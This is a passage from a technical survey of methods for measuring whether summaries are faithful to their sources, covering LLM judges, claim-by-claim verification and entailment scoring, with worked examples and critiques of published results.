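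The mean could also fit better simply because the judge makes errors. A single false alarm turns a strict score from 1 to 0 but barely changes a mean, so an unreliable judge can make strict human raters look as if they were averaging. *Averaging Bias* accounts for this with a limit on the judge's error rate per sentence. The comparison is valid only if that rate is below 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other. For the other two benchmarks, the paper calculates that any judge better than a coin toss is good enough.

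To estimate the error rates, an annotator labeled every sentence in 25 summaries from each benchmark, 492 sentences in total. Every judge's error rates were below the thresholds. The worst was 28.6%, for Llama-3.1-8B on AggreFact-Other.

The thresholds come from a simplified model, which assumes that every sentence is equally likely to be faithful and that the judge is wrong equally often about faithful and unfaithful sentences. In practice, judges tend to miss errors more often than they raise false alarms. The threshold also depends heavily on the share of sentences that are faithful. For three-sentence summaries, the same model gives a threshold of about 20% if 70% of sentences are faithful, but only about 9% if 90% are. Even Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge, was wrong on 10% to 14% of sentences, so a modest error in the estimated share of faithful sentences could undermine the result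 for AggreFact-CNN, where the evidence is already weak.

A manual review provides more direct evidence. The researchers looked for summaries that people had labeled faithful although all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% of the summaries labeled faithful in AggreFact-CNN, 40% in AggreFact-Other, 7% in DiverSumm and 14% in HaluEval. An annotator then checked the flagged sentences in up to 25 such summaries per benchmark and confirmed these as unfaithful:

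- AggreFact-CNN: 10 of 13 (77%)
- AggreFact-Other: 22 of 28 (79%)
- DiverSumm: 5 of 10 (50%)
- HaluEval: 24 of 27 (89%)

The samples are small. With five out of ten confirmed, the true share for DiverSumm could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. The percentages also apply only to sentences that all five judges flagged, so they don't show how often human labels are wrong in general. But people did pass some summaries with real errors, including swapped names, overstatements and claims attributed to the wrong person.

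It is less certain that those people were averaging. They may have noticed an error and decided that the summary was good enough, or they may have missed it. Someone who overlooks half of all errors will pass a summary with one error more often than a summary with three, so their labels will also resemble a mean. In HaluEval, many of the errors were leftover website text, which a reader might skip. Either way, the labels are lenient towards summaries with a single error.

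This leniency matters to anyone who picks or trains a judge by its agreement with human labels. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 summaries each contain one false sentence, and that people pass 60 of those 100 along with the 900 accurate ones. A perfect judge flags all 100, so it disagrees with the labels 60 times and has 94% agreement. A judge that passes every summary disagrees only 40 times and has 96% agreement. A developer who goes by agreement will therefore choose the second judge, even though it never finds an error.

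Tuning a judge on such labels can teach it the same leniency, because the training penalizes it for flagging errors that people let through. *Averaging Bias* warns of this risk but doesn't train a judge to measure it. If the effect is strong, a judge's measured agreement with people could go up while it becomes less sensitive to isolated errors, the ones most likely to remain as systems improve.

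One precaution is to have people label each sentence and let a program apply the strict rule, but people can still be lenient within a sentence. *Averaging Bias* had judges check the smaller claims inside sentences on two further datasets with human labels for each sentence. For every judge, the mean of those verdicts fit the human labels better than the strict rule did.

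## Checking a summary claim by claim

A sentence can be mostly right and still contain an error that human raters overlook. *Averaging Bias* lists such errors in sentences that people had labeled faithful. One sentence gave the number of a resolution as 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. Another reported that a resolution passed unanimously, although the source records only that "the ayes have it". Sentences in the two datasets these examples come from made 4.7 and 5.0 separate claims on average, so one wrong detail can easily appear among several correct ones.

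Claim-by-claim checking tests each statement separately. The full procedure has five steps:

1. A language model splits the summary into claims, each of which states one thing.
2. The model rewrites any claim that makes no sense alone. "The bridge remains open to cars" becomes "The Mill Bridge remains open to cars".
3. A search program finds the passages in the source that are most relevant to each claim. If the source is short, this step is unnecessary.
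4. A verifier, which may be the same language model, decides whether those passages support the claim.
5. A program combines the verdicts into a score.

The Mill Bridge summary, with its mistake about lorries, contains seven claims:

| Claim | Relevant words in the source | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted to delay repairs to the Mill Bridge until 2027 | "to delay repairs to the Mill Bridge until 2027" | Yes |
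| The vote on the delay was 7-4 | "voted 7-4" | Yes |
| Mayor Ruiz had asked for the delay | "who had asked for the delay" | Yes |
| Mayor Ruiz said costs were up 12% | "said costs were up 12%" | Yes |
| The Mill Bridge is open to cars | "open to cars" | Yes |
| The Mill Bridge is open to lorries | "closed to lorries" | No |
| A petition against the delay drew 3,000 signatures | "drew 3,000 signatures" | Yes |

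The most common score is factual precision:

factual precision = supported claims / all claims

Here it is 6/7, or 0.86. An evaluator can also use the same verdicts to count errors. This summary has one error in 43 words, or 2.3 per 100 words. For a set of summaries, the evaluator can report the average number of errors per summary or the share of summaries with at least one error. The second measure applies the strict rule to claims.

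### Four designs

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known version of this procedure in *FActScore*. They asked three language model systems for biographies of 183 people and checked the facts against Wikipedia. InstructGPT drafted a list of "atomic facts" for each biography, and human annotators corrected it. Other annotators then labeled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. The share of supported facts was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which had a search engine.

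Those scores are far from any ceiling, but the task differed from summarization because the systems received only a name, and two of them had to write from memory. The scores therefore depended on the information a model had about a person, and they fell sharply for obscure people (from 80% to 16% for ChatGPT).

Human labeling cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated the procedure and reported an error rate below 2%. That error is small compared with the 29-point gap between InstructGPT and PerplexityAI. It would be a serious problem when comparing current summarizers, since the average claim scores of the five models in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* differed by at most 1.9 points.

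Es, James and colleagues (2023) designed RAGAS for systems that look up passages before answering a question. It is closer to checking summaries because it measures faithfulness, comparing each answer with the passages the system was given. One prompt tells a language model to turn every sentence of the answer into one or more statements. A second prompt lists all the statements and requires a brief explanation before each yes-or-no verdict. The score is the share of statements that receive a "yes".

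Es and colleagues tested RAGAS on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages, with two answers to each question. In 95% of the pairs, RAGAS gave the higher score to the answer that human annotators judged more faithful. ChatGPT had written both answers but was given the relevant passage for only one. This made the test easy, because the answers differed much more than summaries by two good systems do.

*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) was designed for summaries and skips the splitting step. A language model reads the source and the summary, then assigns each summary sentence to one of nine categories: seven types of factual error, "other error" and "no error". The score is the share of sentences with no error. The Mill Bridge summary would get 2/3, or 0.67, instead of 0.86, even though the verifier would have found the same single mistake. Scores from methods that use different units are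 therefore not comparable.

On news summaries by nine older systems, GPT-4 distinguished faithful from unfaithful sentences with a balanced accuracy of 86.4%. It was much worse at naming the type of error, averaging 42.2% accuracy across the seven types (guessing would give 14.3%). GPT-4o averaged 52.6%. A user can therefore trust FineSurE more to find an error than to name its type.

Checking every fact separately takes many model calls. According to *MiniCheck* (2024), a FActScore biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 facts, and comparing each with five passages takes 130 to 205 checks. MiniCheck replaces the large verifier with a 770-million-parameter model trained to decide whether a document supports a statement. This model matched GPT-4's accuracy on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark at about one four-hundredth of the cost.

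Part of its training data was designed to make the model combine information. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when taken together. For "the bridge is closed to lorries", the pair might be "The bridge is closed to vehicles over 3.5 tonnes" and "All lorries in the area weigh more than 3.5 tonnes". GPT-4 then wrote one document containing both pieces of information and another that omitted one of them, so only the first document supports the claim. Other training examples started from real documents, with sentences removed one at a time to see whether a claim still had support.

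MiniCheck can judge a whole sentence without splitting it first, because its training teaches it to look for every fact in the sentence. Its developers found that a separate splitting step wasn't necessary for this accuracy. The main differences between the four designs are these:

| Method | What it checks | Evidence | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Atomic facts | Wikipedia | Language model with a search step |
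| RAGAS | Short statements | Passages given to the system | Language model, all statements in one prompt |
| FineSurE | Sentences | Source text | Language model that also names the error type |
| MiniCheck | Sentences or shorter claims | Source text | Small model trained for this task |

### Newer versions and their results

Recent methods mostly change one of the five steps. Liu and colleagues ran four of them in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, all with GPT-5.4. FActScore checks every atomic fact. SAFE drops facts irrelevant to the original request, then runs up to five rounds of web searches for each remaining one. VeriScore leaves out opinions and other unverifiable statements, and scores each claim between 0 and 1 instead of giving a yes or no. FaStFact saves time by accepting its model's first verdict when the model's confidence is at least 99.5%.

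When Liu and colleagues turned off web searches and used only the source, the average scores of the five summarizing models were close together on every dataset:

| Source texts | Lowest model | Highest model | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese web novels | 0.771 | 0.789 | 0.018 |
| Scientific papers | 0.724 | 0.752 | 0.028 |
| Groups of news articles | 0.737 | 0.763 | 0.026 |
| Conference talks | 0.721 | 0.748 | 0.027 |
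| EU legislation | 0.779 | 0.803 | 0.024 |

These claim-level scores are close together, but this isn't a ceiling effect, since all the averages are at least 0.19 below the maximum. The models may be similarly accurate, or the verifier may obscure their differences by rejecting many good claims from all of them.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) improves the splitting step by training an 8-billion-parameter model to write claims that a verifier, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, can judge correctly. Together the two models reached an average balanced accuracy of 71.37% across six evaluation settings, better than the other ways of splitting that the researchers tried. At that accuracy, the combination still misses many errors or raises many false alarms. The accuracy corresponds to a Youden's index of 0.43. If that index held for whole summaries,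 a true gap of eight percentage points between two systems would shrink to 3.4.

### What separate checks add

A judge that gives a whole summary one score may form a general impression and never consider a particular detail. Claim-by-claim checking requires a verdict on every extracted statement. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives*, give the example of a *Lord of the Rings* summary in which Sauron is wrongly described as pursuing Gandalf instead of Frodo, who has the Ring. A judge that scored the whole summary gave it 100%, while their claim-level method gave it 75% and identified the false statement.

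Locating an error makes it possible to correct it. Jeong and colleagues gave a language model feedback on the failed claims and had it revise the summary. On a collection of movie scripts, this raised factuality scores by 14 points. But the same metric guided the revisions and measured the improvement, so some of the gain could come from wording that scores higher without being more accurate.

Separate verdicts also let an evaluator give serious errors more weight. FActScore weights every fact equally, so a wrong resolution number lowers the score as much as an invented court ruling. Weighted precision divides the total weight of the supported claims by the total weight of all claims. If the claim about lorries has a weight of 5 because it could send a driver to a closed bridge, and every other claim has a weight of 1, the Mill Bridge summary scores 6/11, or 0.55.

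Different users will disagree about what those weights should be. A driver cares about lorries, while a local reporter may care more about the vote. An evaluator who chooses the weights after seeing the results could also favor a particular system. But unlike a single direct score, a list of errors lets readers apply their own priorities.

### Errors from splitting

Language models can usually split a text into claims without changing its meaning. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. Only one of the 410 misstated the response, and 13 (3.2%) were accurate but made no sense without the surrounding text. The model left out three claims.

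The 3.2% of claims that are unclear matter more when systems score close to the ceiling. If a verifier rejected all of them, a perfectly faithful system would score 0.968. A system that uses more pronouns could lose more points than an equally faithful one that repeats full names.

Splitting a summary into claims can lose the connections between them, even when each claim is clear on its own. Suppose a summary contains the sentence "The council delayed repairs because of the petition," but the petition was against the delay. Splitting the sentence into "The council delayed repairs" and "There was a petition" would produce two supported claims, and the false causal link would go unchecked. The splitter has to keep that link as a separate claim.

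Connections between sentences are harder to preserve. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that combines facts about two people named Dick Hanley as if they were one person. Wikipedia supports each fact for one of the two, so FActScore gives the paragraph 100%. A summary of an article about two companies with similar names could go wrong in the same way.

Splitting can also expose errors that a quick reading would miss. *MiniCheck* gives the example of an interview in which an expert accepts that airlines can't control the weather but says they can control labor problems. A summary reports that some airlines consider both beyond their control, "but experts disagree". This sentence contains four claims, two about the airlines' view and two about the experts' disagreement. Only the claim that experts disagree about the weather is unsupported.

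Finer checks can also raise false alarms. *Averaging Bias* examined sentences that people had labeled faithful but in which all five LLM judges rejected the same smaller claim. These made up 13.9% of the faithful-labeled sentences in one dataset and 9.8% in another. An annotator reviewed ten from each and confirmed a real error in only four from the first and five from the second. The sample is small, but it shows that even a unanimous rejection can be a false alarm, either because the sentence was split badly into claims or because the judges all made the same mistake.

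### Safe claims raise precision

Adding true claims raises precision just as adding true sentences raises a mean over sentences. If the Mill Bridge summary also said that Ruiz is the mayor, that the council held a vote and that the bridge needs repairs, precision would rise from 6/7 to 9/10.

The splitter can have the same effect. It might turn the first claim in the table into three separate claims, that the council voted, that repairs will be late and that the new date is 2027. The same summary would then have nine claims and a precision of 0.89 instead of 0.86. A fair comparison needs the same splitter for every system, and even then the splitter may break one system's summaries into smaller claims than another's because they are written in a different style.

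Gharsallah and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ramprasad and Wallace in which adding empty phrases, such as "the document discusses", could raise the scores given by MiniCheck and a similar verifier, AlignScore. Prompted language models were more resistant.

A system can also keep its precision high by leaving out anything difficult. Min and colleagues acknowledge that FActScore ignores recall, the share of relevant information that a text includes. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, likewise describes FActScore as essentially a measure of precision. For summaries, the corresponding check is coverage, which FineSurE measures separately by comparing the summary with a list of key facts.

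### A verifier's blind spots

Splitting a summary into claims gives the verifier less of the summary to check at once but doesn't improve how well it interprets the source. In tests by Ramnath and colleagues, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked one sentence at a time and still did little better than guessing on changes such as replacing "mushroom" with "tofu".

Jeong and colleagues compared automatic scores with human factuality ratings on two collections of story summaries. FActScore's rank correlation with the human ratings was only 0.19 for short stories and 0.16 for novels. The search step may have missed relevant passages in the novels, which averaged over 120,000 tokens, but it can't easily explain the low correlation for the short stories, which averaged 782 tokens and were short enough for a model to read in full.

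Their own method, which gives the verifier a map of the relationships between characters, reached 0.43 and 0.47, compared with 0.30 and 0.25 without the map. All the language-model steps in it used GPT-4o-mini, so a stronger verifier might need less help. But the result suggests that for long stories, much of the difficulty lies in understanding how facts fit together, and that checking claims separately does not make this easier.

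The definition of an error can also create a ceiling. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used the DeepEval software to score answers to biomedical questions. DeepEval lowers the faithfulness score only for claims that contradict the source, so an invented detail passes if the source doesn't mention the subject. Systems with different search methods all scored between 0.893 and 0.902. A model given no source text scored higher, at 0.978, because its claims had no source to contradict.

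The paper treats the 0.978 as an artifact of the measurement but takes the other systems' high scores as evidence that its prompt suppresses hallucinations. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the measure ignores unsupported additions. The prompt may have worked, but these scores can't show whether it did. If the Mill Bridge summary claimed without support that the bridge dates from 1931, this kind of check would not flag the claim.

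### The ServiceNow contracts again

*Preserving What Matters* tested whether a finer check removes the ceiling on the 445 contracts. Alongside the direct scores, GPT-4.1 produced a claim-level faithfulness score based on FineSurE, which the study defines as faithful facts divided by total facts. The last column of this table shows how many of the contract's key facts each model's summaries covered:

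| Model | Direct faithfulness | Claim-level faithfulness | Key facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 1.00 | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 15% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.97 | 0.98 | 20% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.95 | 0.98 | 15% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.98 | 14% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 0.97 | 0.96 | 17% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.95 | 0.95 | 15% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.93 | 0.95 | 15% |

The claim-level scores have a spread of 0.05, similar to the 0.057 for the direct faithfulness scores, but the order of the models is different. GPT-4o-mini moves from last place to a tie for third, and Claude-3.7-Sonnet drops from a tie for second to sixth. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores, calculated from the rounded averages, is only about 0.3.

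The scores disagree partly because the direct faithfulness mark also penalizes omissions and the claim-level score doesn't. GPT-4o has the highest claim-level score but by far the lowest coverage, at 6%. The researchers usually extracted 60 to 100 facts from a contract, so that amounts to about four to six facts. GPT-4.1-mini covered three times as many and its claim-level score was 0.02 lower. The table can't show whether GPT-4o is more careful or just attempts less.

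The direct hallucination mark is a closer comparison because it is meant to penalize only unsupported content. Its spread was 0.00225, so the claim-level spread is more than 20 times as wide. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-4o and the two Gemini-2.5 models, which is about four standard errors even in the worst case, where each summary scores either 0 or 1.

The two scores also contradict each other. Each Gemini-2.5 model averaged 0.95 on the claim-level check over 445 contracts, so it lost about 22 points in total. The hallucination scores for the same summaries rounded to 1.00, so each model lost at most about two points there. GPT-4.1 made both assessments, so either it found errors in individual claims that it had ignored when scoring whole summaries, or many of its rejections were false alarms. Checking a few dozen rejected claims by hand would have settled the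 question.

On the 100-word summaries of grouped documents, claim-level scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. Internal-L, one of ServiceNow's own models, scored lowest and had the highest direct hallucination mark, about 7 out of 10. *Preserving What Matters* cites high claim-level scores as further evidence that omissions caused the low direct marks. That explanation fits the three models that scored at least 0.96, but not Internal-L or another internal model, which scored 0.81.

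### Counting errors instead of averaging claims

Precision is close to 1 for any system that makes few errors, and differences in summary length can hide how often a system's summaries contain errors. Suppose three systems, Terse, Thorough and Erratic, each summarize the same 500 documents in claims of about six words, and a perfect verifier checks every claim. Terse writes ten claims per summary and makes one error in each of 20 summaries. Thorough writes 40 claims per summary and makes one error in each of 60. Erratic also writes ten claims per summary, but makes eight errors in each of five summaries and none in the rest.

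| System | Precision | Errors per summary | Errors per 100 words | Summaries with any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 0.996 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 4% |
| Thorough | 0.997 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 12% |
| Erratic | 0.992 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 1% |

All three summarizers have a precision that rounds to 0.99 or 1.00. Thorough scores slightly higher than Terse, although its summaries are three times as likely to contain an error, because each error lowers a summary's score by only 1/40, compared with 1/10 for Terse.

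The share of summaries with any error is eight percentage points lower for Terse than for Thorough, or about 4.7 standard errors if the samples are independent. Thorough has higher precision, but only by about one standard error. It also has fewer errors per 100 words, because that measure adjusts for length, as precision does.

Counting errors has an advantage because the summaries differ in length. If Thorough wrote only ten claims per summary and still made 60 errors, its precision would be 0.988, and the gap to Terse would be 4.7 standard errors by either measure.

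Erratic has the smallest share of summaries with errors, but it makes twice as many errors as Terse, all in a few very bad summaries. An evaluator should therefore also report the average number of errors per summary.

False alarms can also exaggerate the difference between systems. If the verifier wrongly rejects 1% of supported claims, the share of summaries with at least one flagged claim rises to 13% for Terse and 41% for Thorough. The gap grows from eight points to 28, mostly because of false alarms.

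People can remove those false alarms by reviewing only the flagged claims. In this example, Terse and Thorough together produce 25,000 claims, and the verifier flags about 330. Checking 330 claims against passages the search step has already found is manageable, and it would bring the shares back to 4% and 12%. If the verifier also missed errors, the reviewers would have to read a sample of the claims it had passed to estimate how many.

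## Scoring whether the source entails the summary

A yes-or-no verifier gives the same verdict to a claim the source states outright and a claim the source barely supports. Entailment scoring keeps the verifier's probability, so in principle it can detect smaller differences between summaries.

One text entails another if someone who reads the first would conclude that the second is true. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of recognizing this relation. An NLI model reads two texts, called the premise and the hypothesis, and gives a probability to each of three labels. If the premise is "The bridge remains open to cars but closed to lorries", these are the correct labels for three hypotheses:

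| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| Cars can use the bridge | Entailment |
| Lorries can use the bridge | Contradiction |
| The bridge dates from 1931 | Neutral (neither of the two) |

The second and third hypotheses would both be hallucinations in a summary. Many methods therefore use only the probability of entailment.

### A grid of sentence pairs

The simplest approach uses the whole article as the premise and the whole summary as the hypothesis. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where this fails. An NLI model assigned a three-sentence summary a 0.91 probability of entailment, although the article did not support the last sentence. NLI models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences, and in pilot experiments they failed on documents of 50 sentences or more.

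The simpler version of SummaC gives the model single sentences instead:

1. Score every source sentence, as the premise, against every summary sentence, as the hypothesis.
2. For each summary sentence, keep only the highest score.
3. Average those scores.

In the same example, the three summary sentences had best-match scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. Their mean is 0.67, and the 0.04 shows which sentence is wrong.

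For the Mill Bridge summary, which wrongly says that lorries can cross, the grid might look like this (the values are invented):

| Source sentence | Summary: the vote | Summary: Mayor Ruiz | Summary: lorries and petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vote | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Mayor Ruiz | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Cars and lorries | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| The petition | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| **Best match** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.05** |

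The mean is 0.67 and the minimum, which works like the strict rule, is 0.05.

Correcting the mistake might hardly change the mean or the minimum. Suppose the last sentence read "The bridge remains open to cars but closed to lorries, and a petition against the delay drew 3,000 signatures." This is faithful, but no single source sentence entails it, because the source covers the bridge and the petition in separate sentences. If its best match scored 0.10, the mean would be 0.69 and the minimum 0.10. The method would have flagged the original sentence for combining two facts, whether or not they were right.

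### How much of the source to show at once

Longer premises solve this problem when the evidence is close together. If the program reads the source in blocks of two sentences, the bridge and the petition fall into the same block, which entails the corrected sentence. But if the article had one more sentence at the start, the block boundary would fall between them. Short blocks also separate pronouns from the names they refer to. For example, a source sentence that begins "He had asked for the delay" doesn't by itself entail anything about Mayor Ruiz.

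Laban and colleagues tested several block sizes on six datasets of news summaries with human labels. The table shows balanced accuracy with two NLI models. One was trained on MultiNLI, a standard set of sentence pairs, and the other on both MultiNLI and VitaminC, a fact-verification dataset.

| Source read as | Summary read as | MultiNLI only | MultiNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | Whole text | 56.4% | 72.1% |
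| Whole text | Sentences | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Paragraphs | Sentences | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| Two-sentence blocks | Sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Sentences | Sentences | 70.3% | 72.1% |
| Sentences | Whole text | 58.7% | 68.4% |

Laban and colleagues call working with sentence pairs crucial, and it was for the first model, but the second did slightly better with the whole article as the premise. Better training can therefore provide much of the benefit of splitting, at least for news articles. Both models score poorly in the last row because one source sentence rarely supports an entire summary.

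Taking the best match also becomes riskier as the source gets longer. If an unsupported statement has a 1% chance of mistakenly getting a high score from any one source sentence, and these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 28% with 33 source sentences and 87% with 200. On long documents, this alone could push most summaries toward the top of the scale.

A second version of SummaC reduces the dependence on one extreme value. For each summary sentence, it counts how many source sentences score in each of 50 equal intervals between 0 and 1, and a small trained layer turns those counts into a score. With the better NLI model, this raised balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 74.4%.

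Even without scoring mistakes, the best match can mislead if the source corrects itself. An article might report that the council promised to pay for repairs and, ten sentences later, that it had withdrawn the offer. The first sentence entails a summary saying that the council will pay, and the maximum score doesn't reflect the second.

AlignScore (Zha et al., 2023) reads the source in chunks of several sentences, so it can combine neighboring facts. Its training also covered several tasks that involve comparing the meaning of two texts, not only NLI. These changes address some of SummaC's weaknesses, but AlignScore can still miss evidence split across two distant chunks.

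Vectara's detector HHEM scores the whole summary against its source, with a threshold of 0.5. For the first version, Vectara fine-tuned an NLI model on data labeled for factual consistency. The source and summary together had to fit into 512 tokens, or fewer than 400 words.

Later versions accept much longer texts but don't necessarily judge them accurately. In Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, which compares two of the company's own models, the open model's balanced accuracy on interview summaries fell from 72% to 63% when the source exceeded 4,608 characters, while the commercial model's stayed at about 78%. On summaries of council meetings, however, both models did better with longer sources, so length isn't the only factor.

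### Splitting and combining long documents

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, compared ways of applying entailment checks to long sources. They gathered eight human-labelled datasets, with sources averaging from about 770 to 7,600 words. GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck decided whether each document supported each summary sentence. A "document" here is one article in a group or one section of a longer text. The researchers then combined the verdicts on different documents in three ways and averaged over summary sentences:

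| How the source is used | GPT-4o | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Whole source at once | 64.1% | not reported |
| Separate documents, highest verdict | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Separate documents, mean verdict | 59.9% | 58.1% |
| Separate documents, lowest verdict | 57.8% | 56.5% |

The highest verdict works best of the three because a summary sentence usually draws on only one document, whereas the lowest verdict requires every document to support every sentence. But even the best balanced accuracy, 64.1%, corresponds to a Youden's index of only 0.28, which shrinks a true gap of eight percentage points between two systems to a measured gap of 2.3.

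Reading the whole source at once made GPT-4o sensitive to the order of the documents. Rearranging groups of news articles that were already in random order changed its accuracy by up to 7.8 points. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend checking documents separately and keeping the highest verdict, which makes order irrelevant with almost no loss of accuracy. With GPT-4o, checking documents separately cost them about $80, compared with $37 for whole sources.

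The study is less informative about fixed-length chunks. It reports that MiniCheck scored 3.7 points higher with natural document boundaries than with its usual chunks, but the score with the usual chunks comes from a rule that passes a whole summary if any one of its sentences is supported. When both methods average over summary sentences, the difference is only one point, 63.3% against 62.3%.

In a separate test of chunk length on six of the datasets, GPT-4o reached 59.6% accuracy with chunks of 1,024 tokens, 49.6% to 53.7% with chunks of 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, and 59.4% with the whole source. Chunk length can't fully explain this pattern. The meeting transcripts average about 1,250 words, so nearly all of them should fit into one 8,192-token chunk, giving the model the same text as in the whole-source setting. Yet accuracy on the transcripts was 50.0% with 8,192-token chunks and 64.3%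 with the whole source. Something else must have differed between the two runs, so the results don't establish a best chunk length.

Whether the mean or the minimum worked better also varied. With whole sources, averaging over summary sentences was slightly better for GPT-4o (64.1% against 63.1%), while the minimum was clearly better for Llama-3.1-8B (61.7% against 57.0%). The gap between the two rules varied much more across individual datasets. On scientific papers from arXiv, GPT-4o reached 73.1% with the minimum and 57.6% with the mean, but on groups of news articles the mean was ahead by 14 points. The rule with the better overall average could therefore be the worse one for a team's own texts.

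### Crowding near 1

Entailment scores can cluster near the maximum even when they have more decimal places than a judge's marks. Vectara published scores from the first version of HHEM for seven example pairs, and six are within 0.01 of 0 or 1. nutrientdocs' *grounding-en*, the documentation for another entailment model, explains that training a model to rank examples tends to make its raw probabilities overconfident. A score of 0.99 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that 99% of such statements are supported.

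Scores may cluster at a ceiling below 1. In *Score Generation Discrepancy in vectara/hallucination_evaluation_model*, dhruv01, a user of a later HHEM version, reported a score of about 0.93 for two identical sentences. If that is typical, a system that copies its source perfectly would appear to have room for improvement.

Small differences between high average entailment scores can reflect wording more than errors. Suppose, as in the earlier averaging example, that one sentence is false in 2% of system A's twenty-sentence summaries and in 10% of system B's. If supported sentences score 0.99 and false ones 0.05, A averages 0.989 and B averages 0.985. If A paraphrases more, so that its supported sentences score only 0.97, its average falls to 0.969. B then scores higher than A despite producing five times as many unfaithful summaries.

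A threshold removes the effect of such differences in wording. If any sentence below 0.5 counts as a failure, A fails on 2% of its summaries and B on 10%, however much A paraphrases. But the program has to apply the threshold to each sentence before it averages. A twenty-sentence summary with one false sentence has a mean of 0.94, so it would pass if the threshold were applied to the mean. With these scores, it would take 11 false sentences to bring the mean below 0.5. The Mill Bridge summary, with a mean of 0.67, would pass too.

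Thresholds also discard useful information. In one of Vectara's example pairs, the source is "A man walks into a bar and buys a drink" and the statement is "A bloke swigs alcohol at a pub". The pair scores 0.61, which is reasonable, since the source doesn't mention alcohol or say that the man drank anything. With a threshold of 0.5, it gets the same verdict as a plain paraphrase that scores 0.996.

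A threshold that suits one model may not suit another. In Vectara's tests on news summaries that people had labeled as hallucinated, the open version of HHEM gave a median score of at least 0.643 for every range of source lengths, so more than half of these summaries passed. The commercial version's median was at most 0.063. Raising the open version's threshold would catch more hallucinations but also reject more faithful summaries. Laban and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset, using summaries with human labels. A team without such labels has to guess a threshold or use the developer's default.

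### Clinical trials: scores near the floor

Entailment scores don't always cluster near the top of the scale. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize the records of 200 completed clinical trials. Each model wrote three summaries per trial, one each for healthcare providers, patients and payers such as insurers, for a total of 1,800. The prompts asked for 150 to 200 words and allowed only information from the record. A small NLI model then estimated the probability that the whole record entailed each summary sentence, and Williams averaged these probabilities for each summary.

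| Model | Mean entailment score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.160 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.251 |

The spread is 0.091, and the distributions of the three models' scores overlap substantially. Gemini's lead is probably not due to chance. If the models' scores are treated as independent, Gemini would be more than two standard errors ahead of each of the others even if every summary scored either 0 or 1 and a model's three summaries of a trial always got the same score. GPT-4o and Claude are only 0.005 apart, so the scores give little reason to prefer either.

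Williams concludes that most sentences are only weakly grounded in the record. If the individual scores are mostly near 0 or 1, a mean of 0.16 would imply that the source supports only about one sentence in six. That seems too low for models that were given the record, and the scoring method could also explain the result. The NLI model had to use a whole record as its premise, a setting in which weaker models did badly in SummaC's tests. The prompts also told the models to acknowledge missing data. A sentence such as "The record does not report side effects" can be accurate, but an NLI model may label it neutral because the record doesn't state it. Gemini could have scored higher because it wrote fewer sentences of this kind or stayed closer to the record's wording.

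One annotator rated 51 of the outputs on six qualities. The entailment score had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the combined ratings (95% interval 0.03 to 0.53). Its correlation with the rating for unsupported claims, the quality closest to faithfulness, was −0.06. With so few ratings, the true correlation could still be modestly positive or negative, but the study provides no evidence that a higher entailment score meant fewer unsupported claims.

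Williams attributes this to a limit of NLI, arguing that a plausible invention can get a normal entailment score because it doesn't contradict the record. But an NLI model should label a statement neutral and give it a low entailment score when the record neither supports nor contradicts it. If the model gave such statements high scores, it made errors on the task it was built for. A stronger NLI model or shorter premises might reduce these errors.

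In a second experiment, Williams added related research abstracts to the prompts, and the mean entailment score rose by 0.0125. With 1,800 pairs of summaries, the measure could detect this tiny change with high statistical significance, but nobody checked whether human readers would find the new summaries more faithful.

### Compared with a prompted judge

Entailment models are usually much cheaper to run than large language models. Laban and colleagues scored about 430 news articles and their summaries per minute on one graphics processor. According to Vectara's *hallucination_evaluation_model*, the open HHEM version uses less than 600 MB of memory and takes about 1.5 seconds to process 2,000 tokens on an ordinary processor. Metry630's *attest grounding large* lists a cost of $0 per 1,000 checks for a small entailment model and about $12.73 for a Claude Opus judge. The $0 excludes hardware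 and electricity, and the figures come from the entailment model's own developer.

Comparing every source sentence with every summary sentence takes a lot of computation for long texts. An article of 33 sentences with a three-sentence summary requires 99 comparisons, while a report of 500 sentences with a twenty-sentence summary requires 10,000. Comparing larger chunks of text reduces that number.

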